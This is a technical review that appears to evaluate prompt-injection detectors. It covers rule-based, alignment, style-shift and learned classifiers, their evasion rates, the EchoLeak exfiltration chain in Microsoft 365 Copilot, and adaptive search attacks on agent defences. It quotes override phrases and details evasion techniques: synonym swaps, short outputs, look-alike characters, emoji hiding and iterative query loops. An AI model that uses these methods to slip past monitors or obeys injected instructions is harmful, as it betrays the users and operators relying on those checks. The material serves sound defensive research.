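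*The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) found a similar weakness in another rule set, whose 75 hand-written patterns had a precision of 99.2% but a TPR of only 14.1%. A small learned classifier had a TPR of about 96%, though the comparison somewhat favours it because its training data covered the same languages and attack types as the test. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) includes a rule-based detector only as a lower bound for judging learned ones.

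### Aligning a paraphrase with a known attack

prompt-shield's sequence-alignment detector is meant to catch the paraphrases that regular expressions miss. It uses the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to find similar stretches in two sequences, such as strands of DNA. Here the sequences are words. The detector compares each input with 187 known attack phrases and uses 15 groups of synonyms to recognise substitutions.

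An exact match earns 3 points, and a synonym from the same group earns 2. A mismatch costs 1 point, as does a gap, which means skipping a word in either sequence. The algorithm fills in a table in which each cell holds the best score for a match ending at that pair of words:

H(i, j) = max{0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(i, j), H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1}

Here, s(i, j) is the score for pairing word *i* of the pattern with word *j* of the input. The zero lets a match begin anywhere, so harmless text before the attack doesn't lower the match's score. Brown University's *The SMITH-WATERMAN ALGORITHM (for Local Alignment)* describes the same procedure for letters, where the result is the highest score in the table.

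Take the pattern "disregard prior rules" and an input that begins "kindly disregard your prior directives":

| Pattern | kindly | disregard | your | prior | directives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| disregard | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| prior | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| rules | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The best match scores 7 points. It gets 3 for "disregard", loses 1 for skipping "your", and gets 3 for "prior" and 2 for "directives", a synonym of "rules".

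The software then normalises the total by sequence length. Munirathinam's published output for this sentence names the same pattern and gives a score of 0.78. That fits dividing by the highest score the pattern could receive, which is 3 points for each of its words:

7 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.78.

The detector fires only above 0.6, so it flags this input.

If the attacker replaces "disregard" with a verb that isn't in any synonym group, the best remaining match is "prior directives", which scores 5 / 9 ≈ 0.56, too low to trigger this pattern. If all the important words are outside the groups, the score drops to zero. A person would still understand the sentence, but the detector scores an unlisted synonym the same as an unrelated word.

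The threshold leaves little room even for listed synonyms. If an attacker replaces every word of an *n*-word pattern with a listed synonym and adds *k* filler words between them, the score is

(2n − k) / 3n.

With no filler, the score is 0.67, just above the threshold. With one filler word, a three-word pattern scores 0.56 and doesn't fire, so the detector needs many versions of the same attack phrase. The example input would score only 5 / 12 ≈ 0.42 against "ignore all previous instructions", although the meaning is almost the same.

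On deepset's test set, adding alignment raised the number of attacks caught from 1 to 14 of 60, with no false alarms on 56 harmless texts. On NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks, it raised false alarms from 3 to 13 (0.9% to 3.8%). Munirathinam traces the increase to requests that pair a verb like "show" with a noun like "instructions".

The planned fix is to raise the threshold from 0.60 to 0.63 and weaken that group of synonyms. If the normalisation works as described above, the new threshold will have no effect on patterns of up to five words. An n-word pattern's score moves in steps of 1/(3n), and no possible score for these patterns falls between the two thresholds. A three-word pattern, for example, can score 0.56 or 0.67 but nothing in between. Any improvement on short phrases would have to come from the change to the synonyms.

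### Detecting a second writer

A third detector looks for an abrupt change in writing style rather than for known phrases, on the theory that an injected document has two authors. It divides the text into windows of 50 tokens, each starting 25 tokens after the previous one. For each window, it calculates nine features, including average sentence length, vocabulary variety, and the shares of command verbs and capital letters.

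The detector scales the nine values so that they add up to 1, then compares neighbouring windows. If their values are *P* and *Q*, and *M* is the average of the two, the difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ).

This difference is zero for identical profiles and grows as they become less similar. The detector fires if the largest difference in the document exceeds a threshold. It skips any text shorter than 100 tokens, because style measurements on so little text are unreliable.

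Many tool outputs are shorter than that. InjecAgent's are typically about 20 tokens long, so the detector would skip almost all of them. In a longer text, a single planted sentence might fill less than half of a window and change the window's features only slightly.

Munirathinam first tested the style detector on 80 generated documents, 30 of which contained injections. The regular expressions caught 24 of the 30, and adding either the style detector or sequence alignment caught all 30, with no false alarms. These results are weak evidence of how the detectors would handle new attacks, because Munirathinam built the documents knowing what the detectors measure. The planted text was mostly forceful commands, often in capitals, inside calm business prose.

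### Attacks based on the source code

Munirathinam tested sequence alignment against an informed attacker using 20 override attacks, of which the detector caught 19. Munirathinam rewrote each attack to keep its meaning without using any words from the synonym groups, and a script checked for leftover words. The detector caught none of the 20 rewritten attacks.

With only 20 attempts, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 16%. The attack was also fairly simple, with one round of rewriting, no feedback from the detector and no automated search.

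The style detector skips texts below a minimum length, and the attack exploited this. Each of the 20 original texts had an injection of about 30 tokens inside roughly 250 tokens of harmless writing, and the detector caught all of them. After Munirathinam removed the harmless writing, every text was under 100 tokens and the detector caught none. The sample size hardly matters here, because the detector never analyses a text that short.

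Whether an attacker can avoid the style detector by keeping the tool's output short depends on where the attacker can write. Someone sending an email can keep it short, but if the mail tool returns 20 emails as one block of text, the total may exceed 100 tokens and the detector will run. The attacker can rely on a short output only if the tool returns each message separately.

Both experiments measure only whether the rewritten texts evade detection. Nobody gave the texts to an agent to test whether the attacks still work, though a capable model would probably still understand most of them.

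### Why the full stack's 20 out of 20 is weaker than it looks

Munirathinam also ran the 20 short texts through prompt-shield's default engine with all its detectors loaded, and the engine blocked all 20. The learned classifier flagged every text, sequence alignment and one regular-expression detector flagged eight each, and two other regular-expression detectors flagged three each. With the classifier off, the engine still blocked 14.

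Munirathinam presents this as partial support for combining different kinds of detector. The result does show that getting past one detector isn't always enough. But the attacker had adapted only to the style detector, by making the texts short, and had no reason to avoid override phrases or listed synonyms, so the other detectors were tested only against a static attack.

An attacker adapting to the whole stack would try to write a short text that avoids the known patterns and synonym groups and gets a low score from the classifier. The default engine wasn't tested even on the 20 texts rewritten to avoid sequence alignment. Munirathinam has planned a larger test against five layers of the defence, with 100 pairs of texts for each condition.

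Meeting every condition is harder than meeting one, and the conditions may conflict if the rewording makes the instruction unclear. A stack may therefore slow an attacker down even if each detector is easy to evade alone, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much. The result without the classifier, 14 out of 20 (70%), is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 48–85%.

The classifier, made by Protect AI, flagged 147 of NotInject's 339 harmless prompts (43.4%) when tested on its own. Relying on it to catch what the rules miss could therefore produce many false positives. It also did not raise the 64.0% detection rate on the Liu templates, so it doesn't reliably help with subtle injections.

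### Held-out documents

Munirathinam ran a more realistic test on 50 documents that nobody had used to tune the detectors: emails, meeting notes, wiki pages, incident reports and specifications. Thirty contained injections written in the same calm tone as the surrounding text. Regular expressions, alignment and the style detector together caught 22 of the 30 and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents.

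The true-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 86%, and the false-positive rate anywhere from 3% to 30%. A false-positive rate of 3% might be tolerable in some agents, but 30% would make the detector unusable. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 30 attacks were independent, and Munirathinam made them from only eight templates.

Results also varied by type of attack. The engine caught all six attempts at data theft, all six at changing the agent's role and all six at misusing tools. It caught three of six instruction overrides and only one of six requests for the system prompt. With six examples per type, even a perfect result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 61%.

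The style detector caught none of the 30 attacks on its own but flagged two harmless wiki pages that switched from a list to ordinary paragraphs. The full engine also had two false alarms, probably on the same pages. If so, removing the style detector would have eliminated every false alarm without losing any detections.

If one tool output in 1,000 carried an injection, as in the earlier example, fewer than 1% of the engine's alarms would be real at its observed detection and false-alarm rates.

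These documents came from templates with names and other details filled in, which can distort results in either direction. In the CASCADE audit, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared the same texts with and without a fixed wrapper. Adding the wrapper reduced the false positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2% and raised the detection rate from 86.0% to 98.0%.

### Speed, explanations and updates

On the project's own benchmark, prompt-shield processes 555 texts per second (about 2 milliseconds each), while the learned classifiers process 10–15 (67–100 milliseconds each). The 555 figure must be for the rules alone, because the classifier that prompt-shield uses managed only 15 per second by itself. Sequence alignment takes under 5 milliseconds for a 500-token text, but the time grows with the length of the text and the number of patterns. At that rate, a 10,000-token web page could take up to 100 milliseconds.

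Reviewers can also trace a rule-based detector's decisions in detail. The detector in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) logs every rule that fired and how the rules combined, such as the extra points it adds when a request for encoded output appears together with an attempt to override instructions. It can log weaker signs without counting them toward the score. A reviewer can use the log to find and correct the rule behind a false alarm.

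Model-based detectors also raise false alarms on harmless text. One detector in Shire and Kim's tests had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but misclassified about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. To reduce these errors, a developer would have to retrain the model or change its threshold, and Shire and Kim found that neither fully solved the problem.

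Adding a rule requires no training, so a defender can respond to a new attack phrase the same day. The prompt-shield feed can only add rules, not disable detectors, but someone who stole the signing key could add a rule that matched almost any text and make the gate block nearly everything the agent reads. Munirathinam understates this risk by arguing that the worst result of a stolen key would be some false positives. The feed also depends on one maintainer, and Munirathinam acknowledges that it would immediately go out of date if that person stopped working on it.

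Publishing a new rule helps against people who reuse old attacks, but an informed attacker can read the update as soon as the defender does and learn which phrase to change next. The attacker can also install the software privately and test new wording without alerting any target.

Munirathinam's optional fatigue tracker lowers the detection threshold for a source that keeps sending texts that score just below it. In one test, ten texts scoring 0.65 got through a threshold of 0.70. The tracker then lowered the threshold to 0.60, and the engine blocked an eleventh text scoring 0.63. The tracker can't detect private testing, but it could stop someone who experiments on the live system, provided the attempts come from the same source.

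Operators can make the rules less predictable by adding private ones. prompt-shield also detects calls to decoy tools, such as a fake administrator console, which no normal task should use. The five default decoy names are public, so operators should replace them. An attacker who never tries to call a decoy will still avoid this check.

The evidence supports using rules as a fast first check, with a threshold or rule set that the operator has tested on harmless outputs from the actual agent. A match can trigger an immediate block or review. Text that doesn't match should still go to the slower detectors, because an informed attacker will have written it to avoid a match.

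## Learned classifiers tested with altered characters and words

A learned classifier can catch some paraphrases that get past prompt-shield's rules, because it has no synonym list for an attacker to read and avoid. To evade it, an attacker looks for changes to an injection's characters or words that lower the classifier's score but leave the instruction clear to the agent's model.

### From characters to a score

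A classifier doesn't process letters directly. A tokeniser first cleans up the text, splits it into rough chunks, usually at spaces, and divides the chunks into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The classifier looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a series of layers, which adjust them according to the surrounding tokens. A final layer produces one value for "injection", z₁, and one for "harmless", z₀, and converts them to a score:

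score = 1 / (1 + e^(z₀ − z₁))

If z₁ is higher than z₀ by 3, the score is 0.95. If an alteration leaves z₁ lower than z₀ by 1, the score drops to 0.27, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 lets the text through.

Replacing letters with look-alikes can help text evade a learned classifier without a reader noticing the change. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks like the Latin "a" but is a different character, so a common word that contains it breaks into tokens that were rare or absent in the classifier's training data. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured the effect on a classifier that detects AI-written text. When 5% of the characters were replaced with look-alikes, 13% of the texts evaded the classifier, rising to 41% when 20% were replaced. Injection classifiers depend on tokens in the same way, though their evasion rates may differ.

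The agent's model has its own tokeniser, and it is usually far larger than the classifier and trained on many more misspelled and encoded texts. It may therefore understand an altered sentence that the classifier can't interpret. The attack works only if the classifier misses the sentence and the agent's model understands it. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* gives this as a reason to use even an imperfect classifier, since fewer attacks can get past two different models.

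Words that split into many tokens can also be a warning sign. If a tokeniser normally represents a 12-letter word as one token but splits the altered version into six, the number of characters per token falls from 12 to 2. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes blocking text with an unusually low ratio. Calculating the ratio takes very little computation, but serial numbers and program code can also have low ratios, and replacing one ordinary word with another barely changes the ratio.

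### Six detectors and twenty methods

In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors against altered characters and altered words: Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, two versions of Protect AI's classifier, Meta's first Prompt Guard, and classifiers from Vijil and NVIDIA. Microsoft launched Prompt Shield in preview in March 2024, with separate checks for attacks by the user and for indirect injections (Zarfati, 2024).

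The test set had 476 injection prompts and 78 jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's own safety training. NVIDIA's classifier detects only jailbreaks, so the injection results cover only the other five detectors.

A program applied twelve character alterations. Some replaced letters with digits, accented letters or look-alike characters. Others inserted spaces or invisible characters, reversed the text, or hid it inside emoji or invisible Unicode tags.

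The eight word-level methods first rank the words by their influence on the classifier, for example by removing each word and measuring how far the score falls. They then replace or misspell the most influential words, using the classifier's response to each attempt to choose the next change.

Hackett and colleagues count an attack as successful if the classifier labels the altered prompt harmless, so their "attack success rate" is what the earlier sections call the evasion rate. The table gives averages for the injection prompts.

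| Detector | Caught before alteration | Evasion by character changes | Evasion by word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 84.15% | 20.26% | 67.87% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 99.85% | 70.44% | 2.76% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 58.92% | 71.98% | 62.91% |
| Protect AI v1 | 38.31% | 77.32% | 95.18% |
| Vijil | 99.08% | 87.95% | 14.76% |

Some of this evasion required no alteration. Azure Prompt Shield missed about 41% of the attacks in their original form. If it also missed the altered versions of those, word changes defeated only

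(62.91 − 41.08) / 58.92 ≈ 37%

of the attacks it could otherwise catch. The figure is approximate because the "before" percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 650, not 476. Hackett and colleagues probably calculated them before removing the jailbreaks from that dataset.

Evasion rates also varied widely by method. Hiding text in emoji evaded every detector every time, while deleting random letters worked only 27% of the time. The emoji method alone accounts for more than 8 percentage points of Protect AI v2's 20% average. The other eleven character methods average about 13% against that detector, no higher than the share of unaltered attacks it missed, so most character changes gave the attacker no advantage against it.

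### Why the ranking reverses

Protect AI v2 was the hardest detector to evade with character changes but the second easiest with word changes. Meta's first Prompt Guard was the hardest to evade with word changes, but it missed 70% of the attacks with altered characters. Vijil's detector was the easiest to evade with character changes and the second hardest with word changes.

Which detector appears more robust depends on how the two columns are combined. If character and word changes count equally, Meta has the lower average evasion rate, at 36.6% compared with 44.1% for Protect AI v2. Counting each of the twenty methods equally reverses the order, with Protect AI v2 at 39.3% and Meta at 43.4%. That second result depends on how many methods of each kind the researchers included. Neither average represents an attacker who can choose the method, because that attacker would use whichever works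 best.

The kind of change that fools a classifier matters more to a developer than the classifier's average result. Software can reverse many character changes before the classifier runs, but it can't restore words that the attacker has replaced. On this evidence, Meta's first Prompt Guard would probably benefit much more from cleaning up the text first than Protect AI v2 would.

Hackett and colleagues tested only attacks, so Meta's 2.76% also has no corresponding false-positive rate. The first Prompt Guard was prone to false alarms, and according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, it detected only 21.2% of jailbreaks in a private benchmark at a 1% false-positive rate. Its apparent resistance to word changes may come partly from a general tendency to flag text, which could also explain Vijil's 14.76%.

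Word changes evaded Protect AI v1 on 95% of injections but only 24% of jailbreaks, while they evaded Vijil on 15% of injections and 36% of jailbreaks. Hackett and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks are harder to disguise by changing single words because they are longer and more complex, but this can't explain why Vijil was evaded more often on jailbreaks.

### Transfer from an open detector to a closed one

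Azure Prompt Shield returns a label without a score, so an attacker who removes one word usually gets the same label back and learns little about that word's influence. Protect AI v2 is open, so anyone can run it privately and measure exactly how much removing a word changes the score.

Hackett and colleagues therefore used Protect AI v2 to rank the words and then tested the altered prompts on Azure Prompt Shield. For injections, these rankings increased evasion for seven of the eight word-level methods. The evasion rate of PWWS, which substitutes synonyms, rose from 61.34% (292 of 476 prompts) to 71.64% (341 prompts).

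Six methods also improved on jailbreaks, but this is weak evidence because there were only 78 jailbreak prompts, and each improvement amounts to one to three additional prompts.

The two classifiers evidently give weight to some of the same words, although different companies trained them. Withholding scores makes a closed detector harder to attack, but an attacker can get part of the missing information from an open one. The attacker still needed many responses from Azure to choose the replacements, and Hackett and colleagues assumed unlimited queries. A person planting text in someone else's email wouldn't see those responses from the victim's system, but they could practise on their own account with the same service, as long as its provider didn't notice or limit the requests.

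### The effect on the protected model

The published rates reflect only how the classifier labeled the prompts. Hackett and colleagues placed each detector in front of GPT-4o-mini but didn't report how often the model followed the altered prompts. They say they checked that the prompts still worked, but acknowledge that this needs a more rigorous, quantitative test.

A method's evasion rate could be much higher than its success rate against the model. A model may be unable to recover text hidden in emoji, and that method would then do no harm despite its perfect evasion rate. Word changes can also weaken the request. In one published example, the alteration turns a request for sensitive information about a patient into a request for only "specific" information.

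*Confidently Wrong* (2026) used an automated program to rewrite injections so they looked harmless, then measured whether they evaded detectors and whether the target model still followed them. The rewriting drove one released detector's miss rate close to 100%, but it also weakened many of the instructions. About 15% of the attacks (plausible range 9–23%) still worked after Prompt Guard 2 passed them with high confidence. The figure for Protect AI v2 was about 17%. These rates are far below the evasion rate, but they are still a serious risk when an attacker can try several texts.

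The Hackett results are also limited because the published examples are mostly short messages addressed directly to a model. An indirect injection may be one sentence in a long email, where the surrounding text also affects the detector's score.

### Normalising text before the detector

Normalisation converts different ways of writing the same text to one standard form. In the detector interface described earlier, the gate can do this once, before it splits the text and calls any backend, so that rules, classifiers and LLM judges all receive the same normalised text.

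The standard method, called NFKC, converts variants such as full-width letters to their ordinary forms. It does not change the Cyrillic "а", because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin "a". Developers need a separate table to convert such look-alikes. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, applies such a table first, then standardises punctuation, removes accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces.

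This clean-up works very well on the changes it covers. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) deleted zero-width characters, replaced look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC normalization. This restored 97% of the documents with inserted zero-width characters to the original, byte for byte. Those characters had raised the false-positive rate of one detector of AI-written text to 98.5%, and the clean-up brought it back to 1.0%. Unusual characters can therefore cause false alarms as well as evasion, which matters for web pages with messy formatting.

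How much clean-up helps depends on which alterations the developer anticipated. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compared two clean-up programs on models that choose between listed options. The first, designed from a few known alterations, reduced the effect of new Unicode tricks by about 30%. The second covered far more characters and reduced it by more than 90%, but its developer wrote it with those tricks in mind. Against injections disguised in other ways, the second program made no difference in one set of results and reduced their effect by about a quarter in the other.

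*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested an input scanner for a payment protocol used by AI agents. The scanner caught look-alike, zero-width and full-width characters but missed instructions in Base64 or URL encoding, two common ways of representing data as plain characters. A scanner can decode such text before checking it. If an attacker encodes the text several times, the scanner has to decode it repeatedly and check the result each time, with a limit so that it can't run forever.

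Each step can damage legitimate text:

| Alteration | Step that reverses it | Legitimate text at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width or decorative letters | NFKC | Superscripts: 10² becomes 102 |
| Look-alikes from other alphabets | Replacement table | Russian and Greek words |
| Zero-width characters | Deletion | Persian spelling, some combined emoji |
| Added accents | Accent removal | Polish: *kąt* (angle) becomes *kat* (executioner) |
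| Digits in place of letters | Reverse substitution | Order numbers, passwords, program code |
| Replaced words | None | – |

*Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, avoids some of this damage by not normalising web addresses, email addresses and numbers. Six kinds of alteration changed 8.7% of its verdicts without normalisation and 3.0% with it. The exemptions mean that an attacker can still alter text inside a web address. The test also favours the method, since the normaliser reversed changes that the developers had made themselves.

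Normalising only the detector's copy of a document keeps the agent's copy intact, but it leaves a serious gap if normalising deletes hidden text. If an attacker writes an instruction in invisible Unicode tag characters, the normaliser removes them, the detector finds nothing, and the gate passes the original document to the agent with the instruction still in it. The gate should either remove those characters from the agent's copy too or convert them to visible text for the detector.

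*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, cleans the text that enters the agent's prompt. It removes zero-width and direction-changing characters and marks lines that imitate a system or user message. Its final step inserts a zero-width character of its own, so that hostile text can't close the quoted block around it. A normaliser that ran afterwards would delete that character and undo the protection.

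*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends checking both the raw and the normalised text and recording every character that normalisation removes. The raw text preserves evidence of tampering, and normalisation makes the words readable to the detector. Checking both versions roughly doubles the number of detector calls, although the gate can skip the second call when normalisation changes nothing. The gate should also log the normaliser's version, because a new replacement table can change verdicts as much as a new classifier can.

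### Training on altered text

A developer can also add altered attacks to the training data so that the classifier learns the unusual tokens. Shire and Kim trained three classifiers on data that included digit substitutions, look-alikes and zero-width characters. At a threshold of 0.5, all three caught 97–99% of 405 new attacks altered in the same ways. This result doesn't show how the classifiers would handle other kinds of alteration. Protect AI v2, which Shire and Kim did not retrain, caught 91% of the same attacks, which fits its good results against most character changes in the Hackett study.

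Training on altered text can also teach a classifier to treat the alteration itself as a sign of an attack. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guardrail trained on several kinds of altered text. Its false-positive rate was 1.6% on ordinary requests but 19.3% on similar harmless text with random capital letters, even though more than 6,000 training examples had them. With random capitals, it also missed 13.6% of harmful requests, up from 4.1%. For text entirely in capitals, which the developers had not included in training, the false-positive rate was 17.3%. An agent's detector could therefore flag a harmless email because it contains a legal notice in capitals. Developers need to test detectors on altered harmless text as well as altered attacks.

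*DeBERTa-ConPara* found that normalising the training data removed the altered examples the classifier needed to learn from. Training on raw text and normalising only when the classifier was in use worked better.

Resistance to word changes doesn't necessarily carry over to other attacks. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), training against word swaps forced attackers to make more swaps but didn't reliably help against inserted content. Training against inserted content usually helped less with swaps. The tested models score text for other purposes, so this is only indirect evidence about injection detectors.

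### What Meta changed in Prompt Guard 2

Meta narrowed Prompt Guard 2 to explicit override attempts and replaced the first version's separate jailbreak and injection labels with a single "malicious" label. It also added training data from its own attacks on earlier versions.

Another change was to the training objective, to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for giving the correct label. Meta added a penalty based on a quantity called energy:

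E = −log(e^(z₀) + e^(z₁))

Large output values make E strongly negative. Penalizing this on harmless prompts discourages the model from fitting its harmless examples too closely.

Meta's new detector caught 97.5% of attacks in the company's private jailbreak benchmark at a 1% false-positive rate, up from 21.2% for its predecessor. In AgentDojo, with thresholds set so that the agent completed 3% fewer tasks, the share of attacks prevented rose from 67.6% to 81.2%. The much smaller gain in AgentDojo suggests that the private benchmark suits the new detector's narrower aim. Neither test separately measured the effect of the new tokeniser, which Meta changed to resist inserted spaces and broken-up words.

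*Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) examined that tokeniser, which removes every space, applies NFKC, and then chooses the most probable way to divide the resulting string into tokens. Inserted spaces therefore have no effect, but the real word boundaries are lost too. For example, "an ice box" and "a nice box" both become "anicebox", and the tokeniser has to choose one reading.

Most open language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging common pairs of characters. These models usually split the text at word boundaries before merging, so they would keep the two phrases apart. Chester used this difference to write prompts that Prompt Guard 2 scored as safe but the open model Qwen 2.5 still followed. The article gives individual examples but no success rate, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could exploit the weakness.

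Meta's change therefore fixed one mismatch but left another. A developer could reduce the problem by also running a detector whose tokeniser keeps spaces, since an attacker would then have to find wording that misleads both detectors. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends testing whether the detector's tokeniser and the agent's handle unusual characters in the same way.

In Shire and Kim's tests, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of ordinary injections and 32% of those with altered characters, so the alterations explain little of what it missed. Most of the missed attacks probably fall outside the detector's narrow definition of an injection. Meta now tells developers to move to version 2 but warns that attackers may still find ways around it.

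### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a vulnerability, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal some of this information by sending a single email. The attack worked without a click if the employee later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email.

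Microsoft had placed an injection classifier in front of Copilot's model, much like a tool-result gate. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the email got past it with ordinary instructions that seemed addressed to the recipient and never mentioned an AI system. Normalisation wouldn't have helped, because the attack didn't depend on altered characters. Ravia doesn't say whether this classifier was the one Microsoft sells as Prompt Shields, so the rates Hackett and colleagues measured may not apply to it.

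The theft also required several later safeguards to fail:

1. Copilot retrieved the outside email together with the company's internal information, and the model followed its instructions.
2. The model put private data into a web address in its answer. A filter should have removed outside links but didn't recognise one link format.
3. The employee's browser requested the address automatically because the answer presented it as an image.
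4. A browser policy restricted image requests to approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service could pass the request on to the attacker's server.

Blocking any of these steps would have stopped the automatic theft, even though the classifier had missed the email. A check on tool calls might not have helped, because the data left through Copilot's answer. A check on that answer, or on the addresses the browser could load, would have been more likely to stop it.

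Microsoft rated the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. It deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published their findings in June.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft began removing the overlooked link format and embedded images from incoming outside content, and added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. These measures don't require a detector to recognise the attack, but restricting outside communications can make Copilot less useful when the answer is in a customer's email.

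Microsoft (2025) describes the same priority in its general account of its defences. Its classifier learns from known injection techniques and can miss some attacks, so the company also blocks known routes for stealing data, limits which files Copilot can use and asks for the user's approval before some actions. A better-trained classifier might have caught the EchoLeak email, though Ravia points out that good collections of real injections are scarce. An email asking its recipient to gather project files may also be legitimate, so a classifier that flagged every such request would block a lot of normal office mail.

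## Adaptive attacks on twelve published defences

The word-level attacks on classifiers only had to get a text past the detector. A stronger adaptive attacker rewrites the whole injection and tests it on the complete agent. Most results are therefore attack success rates rather than evasion rates.

### Eight agent defences under full access

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan et al., 2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent. Three were detectors, and the others changed the prompt, paraphrased the tool output or retrained the model.

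The attacker in these tests had full access to the agent's model, the detector and their prompts. A program placed a string of tokens next to the planted instruction and improved it using gradients, which estimate how changing each token would affect a model's output. To get past a detector, it minimised two losses together:

L = α L_attack + (1 − α) L_detect

The first loss is low when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, and the second is low when the detector is likely to output "harmless". The weight α sets the balance between them.

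Attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. Protect AI's classifier had detected 61% of the original injections. After attackers added strings to the injections, it detected 1% of those aimed at one agent and 10% of those aimed at the other. The detection rate of an LLM judge running on the small model Vicuna-7B fell from 34% to zero.

The third detector flagged text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught 65% of ordinary gradient attacks, which tend to produce gibberish. When Zhan and colleagues switched to a method that builds the attack string from left to right and favours readable text, the detection rate dropped to 1%.

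These results are a worst case for the defender, because the attacks used the model's gradients and few attackers have those for a commercial agent. The agents ran on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone and didn't measure how it affected harmless tasks.

### Propose, score, select, update

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 12 defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

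All of the attacks follow the same loop:

1. Propose: the attacker writes one or more candidate texts.
2. Score: the attacker submits them to the defended system and rates the results.
3. Select: the attacker keeps the most promising candidates.
4. Update: the attacker uses them to change how the next candidates are written.

A person can run this loop by hand. In the automated search that Nasr and colleagues used on agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed eight candidates at a time, based on earlier attempts and their results. A second language model rated each result from 1 to 10. The software kept a varied pool of good candidates so that the search didn't just keep trying variations of one idea. The search stopped after at most 800 queries.

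Most early attempts fail, and an attacker who knew only that would be guessing almost at random. The rating from 1 to 10 helps because it can distinguish an agent that ignored the text from one that considered following it.

Another version of the attack used reinforcement learning. The attacker model had five tries per session and received the previous output and score before each new try. After a batch of sessions, the training software adjusted the model's weights to favour what had worked. The model also received the methodology section of the paper describing the defence.

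### What attackers learn from each response

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access. With full model access, an attacker can calculate gradients and inspect internal states. With access to scores, the attacker can send any text and receive a probability or confidence value. At the lowest level, the attacker gets only the final output, such as generated text or a verdict.

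Suppose a detector blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and a rewrite lowers an injection's score from 0.97 to 0.70. An attacker who sees the scores can tell that the rewrite helped, but one who sees only the verdicts can't, because both versions are blocked. An attacker with full access to the detector can also estimate which change to try next before submitting anything.

A detector's yes-or-no verdict still helps an attacker who can also observe the agent. In the *PIArena* (2026) attack, a model rewrites the injection to be less conspicuous if the defence detected it, or more forceful if it passed but the agent ignored it. An application can hide this difference by giving the same error message in both cases.

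An attack can succeed more often without gradients than with them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compared a gradient attack with a search that used only the agent's responses. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, the search succeeded 45.2% of the time and the gradient attack 24.1%. Choosing token changes at random did about as well as using gradients to choose them.

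### Four filters

Nasr and colleagues used 80 AgentDojo scenarios to test four detectors: Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Model Armor, a proprietary Google service. The search received each detector's flag and confidence score. The table gives results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one column for GPT-5 Mini.

| Detector | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed | Search attack success, GPT-5 Mini |
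|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |

Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor barely reduced the static attack on Gemini, so their failure against the search is unsurprising. PIGuard's result is more informative because it stopped every static attack, yet the search still succeeded against it in 71% of scenarios (plausible range 60–80%).

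PIGuard made the attack harder. Successful searches needed a median of 46 queries instead of 13, excluding scenarios where all 800 queries failed. However, the agent completed only about half as many user tasks. Nasr and colleagues question whether PIGuard would keep its advantage if an operator raised its threshold to get an acceptable false-positive rate.

Protect AI's classifier sometimes misclassified the secret that the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it. Nasr and colleagues excluded those attack goals from the Protect AI results, so the classifier's 81% on GPT-5 Mini covers different scenarios from the 75% without a detector. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the classifier helped the attacker.

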